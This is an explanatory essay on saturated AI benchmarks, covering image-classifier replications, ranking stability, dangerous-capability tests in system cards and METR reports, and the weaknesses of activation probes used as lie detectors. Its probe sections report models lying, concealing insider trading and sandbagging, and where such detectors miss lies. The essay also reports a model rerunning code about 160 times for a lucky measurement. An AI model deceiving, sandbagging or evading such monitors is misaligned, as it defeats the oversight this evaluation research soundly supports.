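accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a probit value back into an accuracy. Raising the average difficulty μ lowers every classifier by the same amount on the probit scale and leaves their order unchanged. The CIFAR-10 results fit a new test with a higher μ and the same σ. This makes the new test harder in a simple sense, without making it a test of something different.

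For ImageNet, the researchers could check how much the choice of images matters. They had shown each candidate photograph to at least ten paid annotators, who marked whether it belonged to its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of annotators who accepted them | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
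|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's acceptance rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accepted by at least 70% of annotators | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest acceptance rates in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing only the rule for selecting images moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as the whole range of scores among the convolutional networks after AlexNet. With the most widely accepted images, models scored higher on the new test than on their own dataset's test. Choosing easier images is therefore enough to produce this result, which some models also show in a transfer matrix.

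Scores fell by nearly 12 points on the first of these sets, even though matching the acceptance rates should have made it about as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to chance in the annotators' judgements. If 60 percent of people would accept an image, at least eight out of ten annotators will accept it about 17 percent of the time. The new pool contained many more doubtful images than ImageNet, so more of them entered the new set by chance.

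With 40 annotators per image, the acceptance rate was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop. About 70 percent of the drop therefore seems to come from images that are harder to recognize. The rest could come from overfitting or from differences that acceptance rates don't capture.

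### When a new test is different

If one test is just a harder version of another, models' scores on the two should lie along a common line, but if it tests something different, the scores should scatter. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines by comparing more than 3,000 models' accuracy on the test from their training dataset with their accuracy on another test, using the probit scale. These experiments mostly varied the type of model, its settings and the amount of training, whereas a transfer matrix varies the training dataset.

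The fits are very close. R², the share of the variation in the second score that the first accounts for, is 0.995 for the 2019 rebuild of CIFAR-10 and 0.996 for the rebuild of ImageNet. It is 0.991 for CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years.

Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, is an exception. Models with 95 percent accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50 percent, the level of random guessing, and 95 percent on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so the new images also test whether a model can handle unfamiliar staining. Scores on the familiar hospitals' images can't be used to predict which of these models will work at the new hospital, even if they rank the models reliably on those familiar images.

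Even a very close fit is weak evidence about small differences between the best models. Suppose about two thirds of the models score between 78 and 96 percent on the new test. With an R² of 0.995, a model near 90 percent would typically lie about 0.6 points off the line. That is small compared with the range of scores, but enough to reverse a half-point lead.

### Hardt's case for rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Under statistical theory, test sets should have been locked away, but researchers published them and tuned models against them for years. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that benchmarks worked anyway because model rankings carried over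 to other datasets, although the scores did not.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet in almost everything except size. It has 1,000 classes unrelated to ImageNet's, filled with web images that were labeled from their captions without human checking. They trained six network designs from scratch on each dataset, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The best design scored about 85 percent on ImageNet and 50 percent on ImageNot, but the six ranked in the same order on both. This is good evidence that the major advances made on ImageNet did not depend on its particular images. It is weaker evidence about rankings of models with similar scores, because the six designs cover a decade of progress.

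Salaudeen and Hardt also give a simple reason to trust rankings more than scores. If 30 percent of the labels in a 1,000-class benchmark are replaced at random, models that score 90 and 80 percent with the original labels will score about 63 and 56 percent. The scores are badly wrong, but the better model still leads. On 1,000 images, however, its lead falls from 6.3 standard errors to 3.2, and a smaller lead could become impossible to distinguish from noise.

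Language models have made rankings less stable, because developers choose their own training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out that some models have trained on much more material resembling a benchmark's task than others have. This distorts comparisons even if no test question has leaked.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 language models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76 percent of pairs. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training set, the average rose to 0.76, or 88 percent of pairs.

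*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement between two mathematics benchmarks, using reinforcement learning without separate training data. This fits the HeadQA results, where a little reinforcement learning made up for what looked like unfamiliarity with the test.

Preparing the models equally therefore restores much of the stability that Hardt describes, but the ranking then shows which model would be best after further training. Someone who wants to use a model as it is needs the ranking without that training. Zhang and colleagues also tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and evaluators often can't fine-tune the leading commercial models.

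Hardt acknowledges that combining several benchmarks adds another source of instability. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks, and a leaderboard orders models by their average rank. A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

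### Rankings of tied models

Hardt's argument is little help when the top models tie. If five models are equally good, a second test has only one chance in 120 of putting them in the same order as the first, and one in five of producing the same leader. The five best models in the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment were nearly tied, scoring between 96.9 and 97.1 percent on the original test. On the new images the leader stayed first, but the fifth model moved up to second and the third fell to fifth. Their confidence intervals overlap on both tests, so these changes are almost no evidence of which model is better.

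A high rank correlation can hide this. Sixty-one models form 1,830 pairs, and only ten of those are within the top five, so reversing the order of the top five would lower Kendall's tau by just 0.011. Studies that find stable rankings across a wide range of models don't show that the order of the top models is reliable, which is what readers of a saturated leaderboard usually want to know.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly handle ties in a chart comparing two of their benchmarks by lining up the two rankings as closely as the confidence intervals allow, so that the chart shows only statistically significant changes in rank. On a saturated test, this method would leave the top models without a definite order. Fine-tuning them all equally would remove differences in preparation, but models of nearly equal ability would still tie.

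## Saturated tests of dangerous capabilities and of lie detectors

AI developers test new models for abilities that could cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make a biological weapon, or doing AI research without people. They usually want to show that a model stays below a danger threshold rather than rank models on a leaderboard.

An easy test can do this only when the model fails it. A pupil who can't add a half and a half won't pass a university algebra exam, but a pupil who can may or may not pass. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would pass an easy test 99 percent of the time. The value of the result depends on how many models without the ability pass too:

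| | 20% of models without the ability pass | 95% of models without the ability pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After a fail | 1% | 17% |
| After a pass | 83% | 51% |

When nearly every model passes a test, a pass gives the evaluator little new information. A fail is still evidence that the ability is missing, but few models fail. Item response theory leads to the same conclusion. If a model solves every item, the best-fitting estimate of its ability is infinite, so the test sets a lower limit on the ability but no upper limit.

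A low score is strong evidence only if the evaluator got the model's best effort. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes a task in which models speed up computer code. With the standard software tools, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster, just below the mark set for eight hours of expert work. With experimental tools, it made the code 427 times faster, well above the mark for 40 hours.

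A lie detector's high score on an easy test isn't enough for reassurance, because a detector that catches every clumsy lie may still miss subtle ones. A detector that misses clumsy lies is clearly inadequate. For dangerous capabilities, the reassuring result is a low score, and it can justify reassurance even when the test is easy.

### Hacking tests

*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), a news report from July, cites David Slater, co-founder of a firm that tests systems by attacking them. Slater said that his team's AI agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 the team considered those tests "totally saturated". His firm has an interest in making such agents look capable, but developers' documents partly support his account.

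The clearest case is Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking contests. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had also scored 100 percent, so Cybench can't separate the two models. CyberGym, a public test in which models try to reproduce known flaws in real software, was not yet saturated in April. On its 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent, a gap of about ten standard errors.

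Saturated tests also confused the public debate about Mythos Preview. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explained that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This hid Mythos Preview's large lead in developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The lead became clear once evaluators, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the stronger April version.

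Anthropic turned to real software for better evidence. In one new test, the model gets 50 groups of crashes in the Firefox browser's code and must turn one into a working exploit, with five attempts per group. Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6, but almost all its successes used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts are much less independent than they look. Mythos Preview still led in a second version without those bugs.

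Outside testers also used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain several break-ins together. Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete an attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed on a range that simulates industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox (an isolated environment for running code).

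Those failures are useful because they suggest an upper limit, though only for the computing budget the testers allowed. The model's results were still improving when the budget ran out, so a longer attempt might have succeeded.

By September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 included the Firefox test alongside ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's hacking tests. These tests can still rank models, but a ranking alone doesn't show that the better model is below a danger threshold.

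### Passing a threshold before reaching the ceiling

A capability test can stop being useful for ruling out danger long before models reach the maximum score. The April system card gives thresholds for several biology and AI research tasks. The threshold for the virology questions is the average score of human experts, and the thresholds for the AI research tasks correspond to several hours of expert work.

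| Test | Threshold | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, first | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task, second | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Speeding up language model training | 4-fold | 34-fold | 52-fold |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 90% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

On the virology questions, Mythos Preview scores more than twice as high as the experts but still far below a perfect score. The test can therefore still show progress between models, although it can no longer show that either model lacks expert knowledge. The same is true of the training task, where a speedup has no fixed maximum. Anthropic stopped reporting research tasks with a fixed maximum score because they no longer separated recent models. It also left out biology tests that the older Claude Opus 4.5 had already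 saturated.

Anthropic had used the AI research tasks as "rule-out" tests, because a model that failed them lacked abilities it would probably need to speed up AI research substantially. In the April card, Anthropic concludes that the suite "no longer provides evidence" that models are below the thresholds of concern. It also states that Mythos Preview beats the top human thresholds on all of these tasks, but the card's table shows the model 13 points short on the compiler task. That one failure is weak reassurance, because a model might speed up AI research without being good at writing compilers.

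### What replaced the biology tests

In biology, Anthropic relied more on experts and on trials with people. More than a dozen specialists tried to use Mythos Preview to plan an attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

In another trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of critical error, any of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 errors notable.

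| Help available | Participants | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

This test is not yet saturated, so it is better evidence of a limit than the virology questions. The groups are small, but an average of 4.3 is well above 1.8, and all but two participants made at least four critical errors. The trial covers only written plans, and carrying out even a perfect protocol would be difficult, so it is a cautious test of the danger.

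Trials with people also take time, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview and used automated tests to check that this version had similar abilities to the released one. That check depends on how well the automated tests can tell models apart. The virology questions could probably reveal a large difference, but a task with scores above 0.9 might not. The hacking results show that two versions of the same model can differ considerably.

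### What replaced the autonomy tests

The main evidence about autonomy, the ability to do long projects without people, became Anthropic's experience of using the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model. Such a discussion could correct misunderstandings but could also pressure employees, so the first answers are worth publishing.

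The card also lists mistakes that a good researcher would be unlikely to make. In one case, the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky speed measurement. Examples like this show real weaknesses, but a few selected examples can't show how often the model makes such mistakes.

Anthropic also estimated Mythos Preview's overall ability with Ho and colleagues' S-curve method, using hundreds of benchmarks. Most of them were too easy for the model, which made the estimate very uncertain. The capability trend steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the bend. Combining many saturated tests doesn't solve the problem, because a reliable combined score still requires some tests near the model's level.

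Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The most important reason it gave for this conclusion was daily use of the model. The judgement may well be sound, but outsiders can't check it as they could check a test that the model failed.

### METR's search for an upper limit

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, ran into the same problem. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger collection as nearly saturated.

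A METR employee's personal post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates that the best models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. It puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. According to Understanding AI, a news site, the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.4 times the lower limit. The interval is lopsided because the tasks the model solved set a fairly firm lower limit, but it failed too few to set a good upper one.

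The estimate also depends on which tasks METR counts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the collection, lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40 percent. Errors in the estimated task lengths may also have inflated the leading models' horizons, and one rough correction would reduce those horizons by about 30 percent.

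Adding long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Models also improve while the tasks are being developed. In a reply quoted in the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR staff acknowledge that MirrorCode, a new collection, seems to have become partly saturated while they were still developing it.

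METR's evaluations of new models came to rely more on other evidence:

- **June, Claude Mythos 5.** METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. It also used past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It judged the model probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.
- **September, Claude Mythos 5.1.** METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It added a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task.
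- **November, Claude Mythos 5.2.** METR (2026) again used a questionnaire and an interview, along with a contest to train a small language model quickly. It thought full automation of AI research unlikely but was uncertain.

This evidence covers more than METR's own tasks could, but much of it comes from the company being evaluated. Anthropic could also review and edit the September and November summaries, although METR drafted them and approved the final text. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

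### How researchers test lie detectors

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build a lie detector, researchers train a probe on replies labelled as honest or as lies. The easiest way to collect lies is to instruct a model to lie, so many probes are trained on instructed lies. Researchers hope these probes will also detect lies that nobody asked for.

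The usual score is AUROC, another name for the AUC used for detectors of machine-written text. Here it is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. If a probe gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies 0.6 and 0.1, it correctly orders three of the four pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so its AUROC is 0.75.

A probe with a respectable AUROC can still miss many lies if it must raise few false alarms. Suppose the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the evaluator accepts false alarms on 1 percent of honest replies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 then catches 83 percent of lies. At 0.95 it catches half of them, at 0.87 about 23 percent, and at 0.67 about 4 percent.

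### From role-play to other lies

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on deception in role-play scenarios, using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They tested it on three other datasets. Two involve insider trading, where the model either conceals the trade in a report or lies when asked to confirm it. The third involves *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

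The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on the insider trading confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider trading sets and 0.869 on sandbagging. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these lies, but the role-play probe had not learned to use it.

Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into 100 components and used labelled target data to select between 8 and 15 useful ones. A probe trained only on role-play, but restricted to the selected components, reached 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. Role-play data can support a much better detector, but the components that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred. These results come from one model and one training dataset, so other combinations may transfer better or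 worse.

### Native scores of 0.99

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, ran a larger experiment with four open models. They trained probes on replies to true-or-false questions, where an instruction told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. They kept the statements used for training and testing separate, then tested the probes on three other kinds of lie:

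- In *harm-pressure choice*, a user states a harmful purpose and the model picks a different answer from its usual one.
- In *harm-pressure knowledge*, it falsely denies knowing the answer to such a user.
- In the *convincing game*, it claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself.

The table gives the AUROC of probes with the most training data and full access to the activations. The native scores are for the largest probe, and the transfer scores are averages over five probe sizes. A dash means the dataset had no such lies from that model.

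| Kind of lie | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Qwen 72B | Gemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies (native) | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.492 | 0.471 | 0.743 | – |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | 0.559 | 0.678 | 0.870 | – |
| Harm-pressure knowledge, denials only | 0.623 | 0.689 | 0.624 | – |
| Convincing game | 0.806 | – | – | 0.793 |

No transfer score is higher than the native score, so the second warning sign, a higher score on another dataset's test, is absent. The transfer scores average 0.67, and two are slightly worse than guessing. The native test is still clearly too easy to show how good these detectors are. The results also don't show how easy instructed lies are for probes trained on other kinds of lies, because Goyal and colleagues trained only on instructed lies.

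A likely reason for the high native scores is that the probes partly detect the instruction to lie. They aren't given the instruction, but the activations may reflect it. Goyal and colleagues suggest this explanation and note that Llama's transfer scores are best on the convincing game, where some lies also follow an instruction. Even probes given only the words of the question and reply averaged 0.86 on instructed lies, so the wording seems to contain cues too.

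Part of the drop may come from the test format. A harm-pressure choice can be a single letter, which gives a probe much less input than a sentence does. But Qwen's probe scored 0.743 on these replies, so they contain some usable information.

### What native scores alone would suggest

An evaluator who saw only the native scores would probably conclude that lie detection was nearly solved. The bell-curve estimate is that a detector with those scores catches about five lies in six, while one with the average transfer score catches about one in 23.

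An evaluator relying on native scores would also have reason to collect more instructed lies. Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 replies raised the native AUROC by about 0.05 for probes with full access, but lowered the average transfer AUROC from 0.695 to 0.668. Transfer improved for four of the eleven combinations of model and lie type and got worse for the other seven. Goyal and colleagues think the extra data may fit a probe more closely to one kind of lie.

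Native scores also would not show which lies are hard to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each of ten deception datasets. Nine of these native probes scored at least 0.993, which makes those nine datasets look almost equally easy. But a single probe trained on simple facts, with instructions to be honest or deceptive, scored from 0.374 to 0.984 across the ten.

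The probe scored lowest on a set of lies told under pressure, where it tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully answered a question about faulty aircraft software, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to a model stepping out of its assigned role. A native test on simple facts could not have revealed this, because it contains no roles that call for lying.

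The highest score, 0.984, was on the convincing game, where Goyal and colleagues' probes scored about 0.8. The two studies used different models and training methods, so a kind of lie that is easy for one detector may be fairly hard for another.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so the higher average overstates how well a new detector would do. In a fairer test on artificial examples, the probe built for a given kind of deception beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases. An evaluator who knows which lies matter can often build a better detector, but needs examples of those lies to test it.

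## Choosing benchmarks and reporting results

A benchmark that can't distinguish between the best models may still be useful for other purposes, so an evaluator should decide what a test is for before choosing one. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises independent evaluators to decide why they are testing and what they want to measure before they survey the available benchmarks. The network has ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union. In August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) was taking comments on a draft framework for building assessments around an organization's own objectives.

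### What an easy benchmark is still good for

| Purpose | Value of an easy benchmark |
|---|---|
| Ranking the top models | Little, because chance could explain the gaps |
| Ranking weaker models | Good, if their scores are still spread out |
| Catching regressions | Good for the skills it covers |
| Showing that a model meets a minimum | Good, if the answer key is accurate |
| Testing generalization | A low transfer score is a warning, but a high one means little |

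GPQA Diamond is saturated for the leading models, but it still separates them from weaker models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists scores of 94.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.7 percent for Sarvam-105B, the best Indian model. The benchmark has 198 items, so that gap is about 4.6 standard errors.

A *regression* is the loss of an ability that a model had before an update. Suppose the old version solves 990 of 1,000 easy items, and the new version fails 25 of those but solves five that the old one failed. The new version scores 970, a drop of 20 items, or about 3.7 standard errors. An easy test is useful for detecting regressions because the old version solved nearly every item, so a loss can show up on almost any of them.

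Showing that an update did no harm takes more data. A drop that isn't statistically significant may just mean that the test was too small. An *equivalence test* checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin chosen in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this test to claims that shrinking a model doesn't reduce its accuracy. Its audit plan labels a claim underpowered if the test had too few items to support equivalence within two points. If the original and compressed models are equally good but disagree on 5 percent of items, an evaluator needs about 1,070 items for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within that margin. At 10 percent disagreement, the evaluator needs twice as many.

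*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds a useful check, which is to compare two samples of answers from the same model. If the method often finds a difference between them, its error estimates are too small.

A saturated benchmark can still show whether a model meets a minimum requirement. If a model solves 495 of 500 representative items, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 97.7 to 99.6 percent, which is enough to show that it meets a 95 percent requirement on tasks like these. Harder items would help only if people will use the model on harder tasks.

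### A procedure for choosing

**Estimate the smallest difference the test can detect.** If two models disagree on a share d of n items, the smallest difference that an evaluator will detect four times out of five is roughly

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(d / n)

at the usual 5 percent significance level. The share d can come from earlier results for two similar models. Without such results, Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons suggests using s(1 − s), where s is the expected score.

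*PolyRoute* (2026), a routing benchmark in twelve languages, reports this calculation for its own test of 322 items. It uses a stricter 1 percent significance level, which raises the factor from 2.8 to 3.42. Its top five fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6 percent of items on average, so the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points. The five systems' scores differ by at most 2.8 points, which is too little to support a ranking.

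*PolyRoute* also does not rank systems within a single language, where there are only about 26 items. This is the right decision, because two systems that disagree on 25 percent of these items would disagree on only six or seven, and even if one system won all of them, the result would not be significant at the 1 percent level. The formula is an approximation and is not accurate for so small a test. It would require a gap of 34 points here, which is impossible because a gap can't be larger than the share of items on which the systems disagree.

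Shallow baselines are worth running, but they need as much tuning as the models under test. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on machine learning and found many cases where a simple method matched or beat newer, more complex ones. In recommender systems, for example, a well-tuned older technique with some extra features outperformed all the newer methods. There is no agreed score at which a baseline disqualifies a benchmark, but a practical check is whether one model's lead over another persists on the items the baseline gets wrong.

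Evaluators can build a **small transfer matrix** by training a model on each of several datasets for the same task and testing every model on every test set. Three datasets require three training runs and nine tests, and each test set gets two scores from models trained on other datasets. Three is the minimum, and more is better, because one unusual training set can distort an average of two scores. Interpreting the scores also requires the checks for class balance, duplicates and wrong labels. Benchmarks without a training set can't have this kind of matrix, so the evaluator has to rely more on the other steps.

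If the best model scores 96 percent on 1,000 items, someone should read all 40 failures. They should also read a random sample of, say, 100 successes, because some items may accept wrong answers. At 15 minutes per item, this takes about 35 hours.

These results usually point to one of four decisions:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The top models differ by more than the smallest detectable difference, and the items are sound | Keep |
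| The top models are too close to separate, but they disagree on many sound items | Extend with more items or repeated runs |
| A shortcut, leaked answers or faulty grading explains much of the scores | Replace |
| The top models solve almost every sound item | Retire from rankings, but keep for catching regressions |

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers set out such procedures before releasing a benchmark. This makes it harder for them to keep a test for as long as it favours a particular model. The saturation index can be a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, but it shouldn't settle the decision, because its classes depend so heavily on the treatment of test size.

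### Remedies and their costs

Often the easiest remedy is to run each model several times on the same questions and average the results, which reduces the noise from models answering the same question differently on different tries. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller in which extra answers per question lowered the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. In Wang's example from SWE-bench Verified, two versions of a model in training differed by 1.7 standard errors with one answer per problem, and by 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints. But repeated runs can't reduce the uncertainty from having only a limited set of questions.

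**More items** reduce both kinds of noise, but halving the noise takes four times as many items. To detect a one-point gap between its top systems at the same significance level, *PolyRoute* would need about 4,200 items, 13 times as many as it has. On a saturated test, most new items of the same kind would also be solved by every top model.

**Harder items** reveal more per item, as long as they aren't too hard. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express an item's usefulness as

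usefulness = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or models already know the item. An item can therefore lose its value because models improve or because it leaks.

Hard items can also be expensive to run. On its regular leaderboard for MirrorCode, a collection of long programming tasks, Epoch AI leaves out the small programs and tests models on 15 larger ones. Each model gets three attempts at implementing each program in each of two languages, for a total of 90 attempts, and each attempt can use up to ten billion tokens and seven days. Because there are only 15 different programs, the standard error of a score near 50 percent could be as large as 13 points if results in the two languages always agreed.

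Benchmark makers usually get hard items with reliable answers by having experts write them. Esposito and Zhang argue that few people can write good items for the best models, because doing so takes deep knowledge of a field, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests. Hiring many less skilled writers mostly produces more easy questions. The cost per useful item should therefore rise faster and faster as models improve.

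Their evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work and so benefits if these workers are valuable. Among more than 1,000 of them, those with the scarcest credentials and hardest tasks earned 35 to 50 percent more per hour than in their main jobs, while those on routine tasks earned almost no premium. This fits the scarcity argument, but the data cover AI work in general and don't show what benchmark items cost. They also can't confirm the model's assumption that costs accelerate.

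The number of hours per item may affect cost more than the hourly rate does. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. That gap is small compared with the difference between a question that takes an hour to write and one that takes a week.

### FrontierCode 2.0

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from the AI coding agent company Cognition, is a current example of an expert-written replacement. It tests whether a model's change to an open-source project is good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. At that rate, 100 tasks take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

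Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average, and the tasks come from 55 percent more projects. Cognition tested eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
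| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Version 1.1 was far from saturated, but its scores lay within 11 points of each other, compared with a span of 28 points on version 2.0. Based on the S-curve, higher difficulty alone would not increase the spread this much. Claude Opus 5.5's odds of success are 1.5 times Kimi K3's on version 1.1 and 3.9 times on version 2.0, so the new tasks distinguish these models more sharply.

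The scoring rule may be part of the reason. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion gets zero, and the new tasks have 43 percent more of these criteria. Stricter scoring also widened the gaps between models in Kelly and colleagues' study of consistency on simple questions.

Version 2.0 probably still can't separate the top two models. The main part of version 1.1 has 100 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. If version 2.0 has a similar number, the standard error of the difference would be up to about 5 points by Wang's rule, and the leader is only 2.7 points ahead.

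Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place on the old test to sixth on the new one. This is some evidence that Cognition didn't design the new test to favour it. The drop may also mean that SWE-2 was better prepared for tasks like the old ones, though these scores can't establish that.

The fairness of the grading is harder to judge. FrontierCode 2.0 deliberately grades models on requirements that the prompt doesn't state, such as fixing the same bug in a related piece of code. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified treated some unstated requirements as serious flaws. Unlike those, FrontierCode's requirements are supposed to be ones that a good developer could infer from the instructions and the existing code. That is a reasonable standard, but it depends on the maintainers' judgement, so an outside audit would be valuable. Cognition strengthened its own checks and changed the project's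 original solution in 80 percent of the tasks.

### Selecting items that models fail

Designers can also make a test harder by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. This takes little work, but it biases the test against those models. Suppose models A and B each solve 800 of 1,000 items, and both fail the same 100. If the designer keeps only the 200 items that A failed, A scores zero and B scores 50 percent, although they did equally well on the original test. Running A again would raise its score a little, because it would not repeat every mistake.

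The method also increases the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model solves 95 percent of the others. It fails about 49 sound items and all 30 faulty ones, so faulty items make up 38 percent of the new test, compared with 3 percent of the old one.

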